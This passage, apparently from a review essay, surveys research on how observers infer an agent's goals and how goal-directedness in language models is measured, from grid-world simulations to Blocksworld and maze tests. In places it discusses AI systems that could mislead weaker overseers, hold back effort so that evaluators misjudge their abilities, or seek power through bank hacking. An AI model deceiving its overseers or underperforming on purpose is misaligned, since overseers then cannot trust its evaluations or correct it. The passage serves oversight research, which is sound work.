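| Nothing: the user chose goal and method | 62 and 82 | 47 and 87 | 52 and 81 |
| The method only | 80 and 51 | 74 and 50 | 69 and 42 |
| The goal and the method | 78 and 48 | 73 and 49 | 69 and 41 |

The large change comes between the first two rows. Carro and Lagnado attribute it to autonomy, since people picked out whichever party had acted knowingly and without outside constraint. The ratings for foresight are harder to justify. The system that follows orders makes the transfers itself and is best placed to notice if the bank reacts, yet people thought the user could foresee the outcome much better. They seem to have rated the system's foresight lower because it had less freedom, although its position in the chain of events had not changed.

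The last two rows are nearly identical, and Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in the causal ratings, even though the AI system serves its user's goal by criminal means in one story and pursues power for itself in the other. An overseer would need to treat these two systems very differently. The participants may have noticed the difference but thought it did not matter for cause or blame. We cannot tell from the ratings, because nobody asked the participants what the system's goal was or what it would do next.

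People also judged the same conduct differently depending on who did it. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants consistently saw the person as more of a cause than they had seen the system in that role. Adding the system's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user as a cause, but not their ratings of the AI system. When the researchers split the system into a language model and a component that acted on its output, participants saw the component as the greater cause.

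Other studies have found mixed results on whether people are generally harsher towards machines. Carro and Lagnado cite research on self-driving vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human. They also cite a study set on a farm, in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company that had made the same decision. The kind of accident seems to matter a good deal, and Carro and Lagnado's own studies all used bank hacking.

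Their stories also specified who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method, so that participants would not dispute the facts. This is sensible for a study of blame, but it meant that participants did not have to infer a goal from an action. Someone who saw only the bank transfers would not know whether the AI system was following an order, had misunderstood a harmless request or wanted the money for itself.

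## Simulations in which the agent's true goal is known

To measure how often an observer infers the wrong goal, an experimenter has to know the right one, which is hard when the agents are people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider asking volunteers to act and then report what they wanted. The volunteers might misreport it, and correcting their reports would require assuming which biases were at work, although those biases are what the experimenter is trying to study. She also can't give a volunteer one bias and remove all the others.

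In a simulation, the experimenter writes the agent's reward function and planner, and a second program acts as the observer. The experimenter can then compare the inferred reward with the true one, and change one thing at a time to see what causes the errors. Most of this work comes from researchers who want robots to understand people, so the observer represents a machine and the agent represents a person. When a person oversees an AI system, these roles are reversed. The same mathematics applies, but the simulated observers can usually search at least as well as the agents they watch, and a person watching a capable AI system may not be able to.

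### Options that only one side knows

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) begins with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells a cheap pack with dull packaging and more peanuts, and an expensive one with flashy packaging. She notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about her choice set, which contained only the flashy pack.

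To measure the harm such mistakes do, Freedman and colleagues simulated agents on four 20-by-20 grids, each with patches of lava and a goal square in one corner. An agent's reward depends on how much lava it crosses, how long it walks and whether it reaches the goal. The observer knows what the goal square is worth but has to infer how lava and walking affect the reward. In each trial, the agent takes the best path in its choice set. The observer applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann formula, once with the agent's real choice set and once with a different one, and the experimenters compare the two beliefs.

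Their first measure is the change in entropy. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and is zero when the observer is certain.

entropy change = H(belief with the right choice set) − H(belief with the wrong choice set)

The result is positive if the mistake made the observer too confident and negative if it made the observer too unsure. The second measure is regret, which here is the true reward the observer loses by acting on the wrong belief instead of the one it would have reached with the right choice set. Regret can be negative because a mistaken belief is sometimes closer to the truth by luck.

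| Observer's choice set compared with the agent's | Does the agent have the best option? | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | Too unsure | −0.04 |
| Overlapping | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | Too unsure | 0.23 |
| Overlapping | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in all five classes, so a typical mistake about the choice set did not change what the observer would do. In these grids, observers who knew of fewer options than the agent tended to be too confident. But the woman who didn't know about the gap in the wall also knew of fewer options, and this left her less confident than she should have been.

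If the observer and the agent swap choice sets, a case from either of the first two rows becomes a case from the other, with the opposite effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the agent would take the same path with either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to be assigned either way round. This doesn't help an observer who always has the smaller set, because she never encounters the cases that would balance her errors.

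In the last row, the agent and the observer each know options that the other doesn't, and only the observer knows the best option. The largest regret in this class was 24.7, compared with 1.6 and 1.2 in the two most similar classes. In one example, the agent dislikes both lava and long walks, but has only two bad paths to choose from and takes the one with slightly less lava. The observer knows that path and several better ones, but not the other bad path. Since the agent appears to have chosen the worst path available, the observer concludes that the agent wants to walk a long way through lava. This is a mixed case, like that of the loose board and the side gate.

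Freedman and colleagues drew most of the choice sets at random, which they concede is unrealistic, but they also tested one based on a plausible human bias. People tend to think of a goal as the place where a trip ends, so this agent considers only paths that finish at the goal square. The best path avoids the lava and never reaches that square. The agent therefore takes a long path through lava, and the observer assumes that it considered the better path and rejected it. The entropy change was −0.614 and the regret was 0.666, so the observer was less confident than it should have been and still acted badly.

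Freedman and colleagues recommend giving the observer a choice set that is too large rather than too small, since this makes the worst class less likely. An observer who plans worse than the agent can't easily follow this advice, because she can't list plans she can't think of. They also leave out every case in which the agent chooses something the observer thought impossible. They consider such cases easy to detect and suggest that the observer should then fall back on some safe policy. A weak observer would probably meet such cases often, and might have to fall back most of the time.

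The observer might also fail to notice them. In these grids, a choice is a whole path, which she sees from start to finish. But a weak chess player watching Kasparov sees one legal move at a time, and no single move looks impossible. His choice set lacks the plan behind the moves, and he can't tell this from what he sees.

### Agents with a known weakness

An observer who plans better than the agent can infer its goal more easily if she knows the agent's weakness. Chan and colleagues started from the standard calculation of a best policy, which repeatedly updates the value of each state using the immediate reward and the discounted value of the states that follow. They changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational agent. For example, one kind overestimates the chance of good outcomes, another overestimates its control over random events, and another looks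 only a few steps ahead.

In 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of irrational agent revealed more about their reward than the perfectly rational agent did, provided that the observer knew both the kind and strength of the irrationality and that the experimenters chose the most revealing strength. Optimistic agents revealed the most, although the experimenters had expected the perfectly rational agent to do so.

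The short-sighted agent can reveal more about its goal than a rational one. A small icy grid has a large reward on the far side of a hole and a smaller one nearby. A rational agent goes round the hole to the large reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so its path doesn't reveal which. An agent that looks five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if that reward is worth anything. An observer who knows how far this agent looks can therefore learn the smaller reward's value from the agent's path.

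Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward, and the observer did about as well as if it had given the true reward a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. When the driver planned three steps ahead and its reward gave enough weight to speed, it overtook by going off the road. The observer then did about as well as if it had given the true reward a probability of 50%.

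The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model of the agent. Suppose the agent looks at most four steps ahead and can see only the reward at the bottom of the grid, so it goes there. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula assumes that the agent also considered the reward at the top. The observer then concludes that the top reward can't be worth much more than the bottom one, even if it is. In the random worlds, using the Boltzmann model for every kind of agent harmed the observer's estimates far more than the irrationality itself did. It could leave the observer with a worse estimate than it had before it saw the agent act.

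A roughly correct model often avoided most of this harm. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted but confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better. In one form, the agent ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and in the other, it discounts the future steeply.

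This is encouraging for an overseer who can see what an AI system tends to overlook. However, all eight kinds of agent fall short of the best policy, which the observer can calculate, and none finds a plan that the observer would miss.

### Agents that plan part of the way

A fixed horizon is a crude description of short-sightedness. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* instead gives its agent a random budget each time it plans, which is the number of states it may examine. The agent searches until the budget runs out, heads for the most promising state it has found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

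The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It starts with ten hypotheses for each goal, each of which pairs the goal with a partial plan. After every step the agent takes, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, using the same kind of limited search it assumes the agent uses. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops the weakest. The observer therefore doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

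Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with two Boltzmann observers on four tasks. One calculated the value of actions by sampling states at random. The other concentrated on the states the agents would visit, which it was given in advance but could not know in practice. The table gives the share of cases in which each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

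| Task | Possible goals | Inverse plan search | Boltzmann, random sampling | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gems behind locked doors | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

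The ordinary Boltzmann observer was best at the taxi task, which has only 125 states. In the gem and server tasks it did no better than guessing, because it ran out of computing time before its calculations converged. The observer with advance knowledge ranked the true goal first more often than inverse plan search in all four tasks, although it usually gave that goal a lower probability. The main advantage of inverse plan search is therefore that it can handle large problems. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that its model of the agent is better.

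Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the observer on agents that did not match its model, including some that planned better than it assumed. In the gem maze, the observer assumed that agents judge distances as if the walls were not there. It ranked the true goal first 73% of the time when they did, and 90% of the time when they measured distances through the maze itself. When the agents planned perfectly, its accuracy rose from 73% to 80% in the maze but fell from 87% to 80% in the block task.

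An observer can therefore underestimate an agent and still infer its goal, at least in a maze. A better planner wastes fewer steps, but the observer's own search could still have found its path. The route through the courtyard was not on the woman's map, so she could not have found it by searching longer.

### Inferring what the agent believes and how far it searches

An observer who doesn't know the agent's weakness can try to learn it from the agent's behaviour. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study agents that choose well but are wrong about what their actions do. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered perfectly for a dry one. The observer knows how the world works and has to infer the agent's beliefs about it.

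The observer starts with tasks whose rewards it already knows. It watches the agent perform them and looks for beliefs that would make sense of the agent's actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. One training task isn't enough, because the observer could explain anything the agent did there by supposing that the agent thinks every action leads straight to the target. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain journeys to different places. Reddy and colleagues can also require the inferred beliefs to stay fairly close to reality.

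In a simulated grid, standard IRL did not recover the reward of an agent with false beliefs. When the observer first learned the beliefs from other tasks, it recovered the reward accurately. This two-stage method succeeds because the observer was given the agent's goals in those tasks. A third method, which tried to infer beliefs and reward together from the same behaviour, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

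Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and the method estimated that they were acting as if the game were slower than it was. A program then used this estimate to infer where each player wanted the craft to go and chose the controls to match. With its help, the players crashed less and landed successfully more often. This suggests the estimate was useful, but nobody knows what the players believed. The program also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have helped even if the estimate was wrong.

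An observer can also try to infer how deeply an agent searches. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes to the blue star when the way to the orange one is hard to find. The Boltzmann formula can't account for this if the two orange routes have the same value, because it depends on how good a route is and not on how hard it is to find. Jacob and colleagues instead treat the amount of search as unknown and infer it along with the reward.

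Jacob and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The new method inferred these depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model found no significant difference between the agents. The new method also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to mistakes about the value of the exits, though some must also have come from randomness in the agents' choices. If their explanation is mostly right, the method can misjudge agents' goals even when it accurately infers how well they plan.

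The experimenters also gave the observer the exact form of the agents' search, so it had to infer only the depth and the values of the exits. They then applied the method to real chess games, where the goal was known to be winning. It inferred more search for stronger players, for those facing stronger opponents and for those with more time per move. However, it predicted only slightly more moves than the best existing method of the same kind (44.2% against 43.8%).

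This method takes little computation because a search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps ahead, so the observer can test all these depths in a single run. But that run has to look as far ahead as the deepest-searching agent the observer wants to recognise, so a weak observer who can search only five steps ahead can't use it to tell an agent that looks 10 steps ahead from one that looks 20.

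### Agents that seem to make no sense

Researchers in automated planning call goal inference goal recognition. Their observers usually compare what the agent did with the cheapest plan for each goal, and they should become less sure when its actions suit none of the goals. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, show that a widely used method does the reverse. It gives each goal the score

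1 / (1 + exp(β × extra cost))

and scales the scores to add up to one. The extra cost is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the agent's observed actions, minus the cost of the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them.

Suppose the exponential term is 1 for the station and 3 for the library. The scores are then 1/2 and 1/4, so the station gets a probability of 67%. If the agent walks in a pointless circle that wastes the same effort with respect to both goals, the terms might grow to 10 and 30. The scores fall to 1/11 and 1/31, but the station's probability rises to 74%. The observer has become more confident, even though the circle gives no evidence of where the agent is going. Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever an agent wastes the same effort with respect to every goal.

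In one simulation, an agent headed for one of three goals and then walked in circles. With β at 0.1, the method assigned the leading goal a probability of 42% when the agent first reached a certain square, 47% when it returned there, and 48% on the tenth visit. In another simulation, with β at 1, an agent zigzagged across the grid, and the method assigned 98% probability to one goal and, a few steps later, over 99% to another.

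To fix this, they let β depend on how sensible the agent has looked so far. For each goal, the observer divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions, and keeps the highest result. This number is 1 if the actions have been perfect for at least one goal, and it falls as they become wasteful for all of them. The observer sets β to a power of this number and replaces the score with exp(−β × extra cost). For the agent walking in circles, the probability of the leading goal then drops from 98% on the first visit to 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth, almost an even split between the three goals.

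This also gives a weak observer some protection. If a man's route looks wasteful for every destination on her list, perhaps because he knows roads she doesn't, she will become less confident in all of them, even without knowing the reason. But it doesn't help when a hidden shortcut, like the courtyard, makes his route look perfect for the wrong destination, because β then stays at 1.

Another remedy is for the observer to learn how agents typically behave when they pursue each goal, rather than assume they take the best route. In *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), the observer learns this from recordings labelled with the goal. The paper's example is a person who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although another route is just as short. If she sets off to the east, an observer who looks only for efficient routes can't tell whether she is going to the grocery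 or to work, but one who has seen her earlier walks will guess that she is going to work.

They tested this on a small grid with agents that made needless turns before every step. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of their method scored 0.84 on a combined measure of missed and false identifications, where 1 is perfect. An older method that assumed efficient behaviour scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, the simplest version scored 0.80 and the older method scored 0.83.

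An observer who learns this way doesn't need to plan as well as the agent. If men going to the station usually turn into the lane, the woman can learn that without finding the courtyard. But somebody has to label the recordings correctly, and the agent's real goal has to be among those in the recordings. If the agent had a new goal, the observer would mistake it for whichever recorded goal best fit the agent's behaviour.

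### Observers with less search than the agent

Some recent work explicitly allows for a limited observer. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) assumes an observer who may not know every path the agent could take, but uses this assumption to help a planner search. The planner first works on the unfinished plans that would look to such an observer as if they were meant for the goal. This method does not measure how often the observer would misidentify a better planner's goal.

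*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) makes the more capable party, a robot, responsible for making its goal clear. The robot uses the observer's model of the situation, instead of its own, to work out what the observer would infer from each action, and chooses actions that lead the observer to the right goal. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* reports that people have often recognised goals sooner from motion that was far from optimal, so the most efficient route isn't always the clearest. The observer doesn't need to plan as well as the robot but does have to trust the robot, because a robot that can predict the observer's inferences could also choose misleading actions.

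The roles are closer to those of AI oversight in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), where people watched a program learn a task by reinforcement learning. Some inferred that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety. That inference could still be right, since an agent might become cautious in training if caution usually gets it to the exit. An experimenter who knew the reward function would still have to test whether the agent stayed cautious when caution no longer helped.

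Present AI systems differ even more from the simulated agents. In most of these simulations, the observer's list of possible goals included the true one, and the observer knew the rules of the world, so it could calculate where each action led. A software agent built on a language model can write programs, send messages and combine tools in ways that nobody has listed. Simulations can show that a particular error in the observer's model is enough to make it infer the wrong goal, but their error rates don't apply to these software agents.

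A language model may also have no goal as definite as the one written into a simulated agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose drives are fairly easy to guess because most animals are trying to eat, escape, fight or mate. The observer is often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and there may be no fact about which combination of the two it has. In that case, an experimenter could still count the observer's failed predictions, but would have no true goal to check the inferred one against.

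## Tests of goal-directedness in language models

An evaluator who has no true goal to check against can still give a language model a goal and see how its behaviour relates to it. Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest tower it can from some blocks, and it builds a middling one. It may be unable to tell which blocks are tallest, or it may be able to tell but not use that ability. A second model that builds the tallest tower may have been trying to, or it may have stacked blocks at random and been lucky. Researchers have designed several measures of goal-directedness to distinguish such cases. Some measure how well the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, and others measure how fully the system uses its abilities for that goal. A model that builds badly but uses all the ability it has would score low on the first kind of measure and high on the second.

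### Agents and devices

The laws of physics explain the path of a thrown stone better than a supposed wish to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison between explanations into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. A thermostat fits either description, since "start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that chose moves for AlphaGo is much simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, while describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

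The observer gives the two descriptions equal probability at the start and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals on her list, and M_device is its average probability over all the rules she considers.

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle had one of the balloons as its goal and took a best step towards it with some fixed probability. The device hypotheses were more than 100 trillion rules that choose the next step from the previous step and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path over 250 million times more probable than the agent description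 did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description made the path about 900 times more probable than the device description did. That factor was nearly 100,000 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The path was inefficient, but the balloon was hard to reach, and simple rules predicted the path badly.

The result also depends on what the observer assumes about agents' goals. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents could change their goals, as in the best of Baker and colleagues' models of a single journey, the triangle was almost certainly an agent. If each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the device description was more probable. A guard who patrols the walls has a purpose, but an observer whose list of possible goals contained only the four balloons would take him for a device, because "turn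 when you meet a wall" predicts his steps.

Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective, and they suggest that it could also take account of the observer's limited computing power. An agent that plans better than the observer is in the same position as the guard. If the observer can't see what the agent's steps are for, a mechanical rule may predict them as well as any goal she can think of.

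### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Even when a system is clearly an agent, one can ask how strongly its behaviour points to a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give the example of a mouse with some cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and runs one way or the other. The observer supposes that the mouse values getting the cheese at 1 and missing it at −1. She predicts its moves with the Boltzmann formula and adjusts β until her predictions are as good as possible. The score is the amount by which they beat random guessing:

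goal-directedness = average ln P(move), best-fitting Boltzmann model − average ln P(move), random choice

If the mouse runs to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 under this model and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under random choice, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. When an agent makes several decisions, their contributions add up, so a longer task can provide more evidence.

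The measure's full name is maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success the mouse might have, the observer uses the most random policy that reaches that level, so her predictions assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

A mouse that runs left or right at random scores zero. Any system that has no influence on the goal also scores zero, however purposeful it looks, like a football supporter who shouts at his television to change the result of a match. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Without that change, the score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

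They also computed scores for agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. As the agents took more random steps, their scores fell towards zero. The scores of perfect agents also fell when the experimenters enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

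When the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search through many possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. In the same grid, this search gave a perfect agent a high score even when the goal included many squares. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the real goal did. An observer who assumed the best-fitting goal was the real one would have thought the agent's goal was narrower than it was.

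The search must also limit what a goal can refer to. If a goal may refer to the agent's own actions, a consistent agent gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting the observer choose which features of the world a goal may refer to, and they remark that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The evaluator therefore has to decide what else in the world the text might be meant to affect. If she leaves out the feature that the system is steering towards, its score may be low even though it is strongly goal-directed. She should therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as evidence that there is none.

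MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a goal only through an intermediate step, its behaviour scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the step as towards the goal. Suppose that a swindler's decisions can affect his retirement only through his bank balance. An observer can then look for evidence of goal-directedness in what he does to the balance today, rather than wait thirty years, though she can't tell from a high score what he wants the money for.

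The measure also does not distinguish a lack of motivation from a lack of ability. A mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but succeeds 80% of the time because its nose is blocked scores 0.19. A mouse with a perfect nose that is sometimes uninterested in the cheese gets the same score if it also reaches the cheese 80% of the time.

### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to correct for ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. The evaluator first tests the abilities that a task requires, one at a time. She then works out the best result those abilities allow, and compares it with the result the model achieved:

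goal-directedness = (observed score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose that random building scores 2, the model scores 5, and the evaluator estimates that the model would score 8 if it fully used its abilities. Its measured goal-directedness is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. If fully using its abilities would actually give a score of 14, the correct value is (5 − 2) / (14 − 2) = 0.25. Underestimating the model's abilities therefore makes it seem more goal-directed than it is. An estimate of 5 would give a value of 1, and the evaluator would conclude that the model was fully using its abilities. Only an estimate below 5 would alert her to the error, because it would give a value above 1, which Everitt and colleagues interpret as a sign that the evaluator has misjudged the abilities.

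The tests took place in Blocksworld, a simulated set of three to five blocks that a model can measure and stack by typing commands. Each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and the model knows that it can measure a block as often as it likes. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
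| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To find the ceiling for the first task, the experimenters recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate one block's height. A simulation then added errors of that size to the real heights, picked the two blocks that looked tallest, and recorded the height of the resulting tower. The average over 10,000 runs is the height the model would achieve if it estimated blocks as carefully during the larger task as it did when estimating was its only task.

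Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The two newest, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came closest to full goal-directedness, but most of the models fell clearly short in some tasks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the wrong towers. All eight models have since had successors, so these scores describe an earlier generation. The experimenters also tried models trained to reason at length, but excluded them because those models kept making up the environment's replies.

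A model's goal-directedness did not always match its performance. None of the models did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet the two leading models scored close to full goal-directedness because they built towers as well during the larger task as when tower-building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers but no better than the others at the larger task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even when encouraged it performed well below what it was capable of.

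These results may have explanations other than a lack of effort. A model might measure carefully when measuring is its only task but lose track of the need for care when it also has to plan towers. That would be a failure of organisation, which is also an ability. Everitt and colleagues ruled out the greater length of the text as the cause. They also checked the logs and found that the models nearly always identified the right approach, although in three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first guess might not be the best one. Alternatively, training might have given the models a competing goal, such as keeping answers short. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low on that goal while fully pursuing the other.

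The method also depends on models trying hard in the separate tests. A model that held back equally in the separate tests and in the whole task would score close to 1, and the evaluator would conclude that it was doing its best with modest abilities. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, and they argue that the shortfall they found supports this, since it would not have appeared otherwise. But the models could have tried harder in the small tasks than in the large one and still not have tried as hard as they could.

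The ceiling also depends on the evaluator's own ability. She has to know how the model's separate abilities combine into a good result, and her simulation follows the best plan she can think of. That plan is easy to find with five blocks. On a harder task, a model that knew a much better plan but used it carelessly might still match her estimate and appear to be doing all it could.

### A maze with a known best route

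An evaluator who can calculate the best action exactly does not need to estimate the ceiling. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete map of a maze as text. OpenAI had released the model in 2025 in a form that lets researchers examine its internal workings. The model moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. A standard search algorithm can use the map to find the shortest route from any square, so the experimenters could mark every move as right or wrong.

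The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The share of correct moves fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in those with the most walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This pattern suggests that the model was trying to reach the goal but some mazes were too hard for it, since a model indifferent to the goal would probably not do almost perfectly in the easy ones.

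Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In a third maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes.

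An observer who assumed that the model acted efficiently would infer from a detour to the key that getting the key was one of its goals. That may be partly right. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always suppress this association. But a model that confidently misread the puzzle as requiring the key would make the same detour. The observer needs some evidence of how the model interpreted the puzzle to tell a preference from a false belief.

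They looked for this evidence in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from these activations what was in each square of the maze. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its estimate of the position of the model or the goal was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it often missed walls. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the probe's map of the maze fell from 75% to 60%. However, a second probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after reasoning, compared with 42% before and 25% for a random guess.

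Arghal and colleagues used the map recovered by the probe to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the recovered one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This method is promising, but the figure probably overstates how many mistakes the method explains. There are only four possible moves, and two of them often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes will look correct by chance even on an inaccurate map. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered one. When the experimenters allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the recovered maps did better than the real one, but allowing more positions also made it easier for a move to count as right.

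The probes show that the activations contain information about the maze, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the model's answer.

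The method is also much harder to apply when the model can't see the whole maze. In trials where unexplored squares stayed hidden, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. The experimenters couldn't tell whether these mistakes came from inability or from a lack of goal-directedness, so they left partly hidden mazes out of the main study.

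Open-ended tasks are even harder to evaluate. If somebody asks a software agent to make a website more popular, no algorithm can list everything the agent might do or calculate the best action, and people may disagree about what counts as success. The evaluator must again judge the agent against the best plan she can think of.

### Failures with no single goal behind them

In all of these tests, the evaluator asks how well behaviour fits some goal. A system that fails to pursue the intended goal may be pursuing another one, but it may also be acting inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in AI models' work is of each kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

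error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around their own average. Suppose a robot should stop after 10 metres. If it always stops at 14, its average squared error is 16, all from bias. If it stops at 6 half the time and at 14 the other half, its average squared error is also 16, but all from variance, because its average position is correct. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

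In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and tried to repair faults in software. The analysis of multiple-choice questions used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For the software, the experiments recorded which automatic tests the repaired program passed. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no correct answer, so the analysis measured only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

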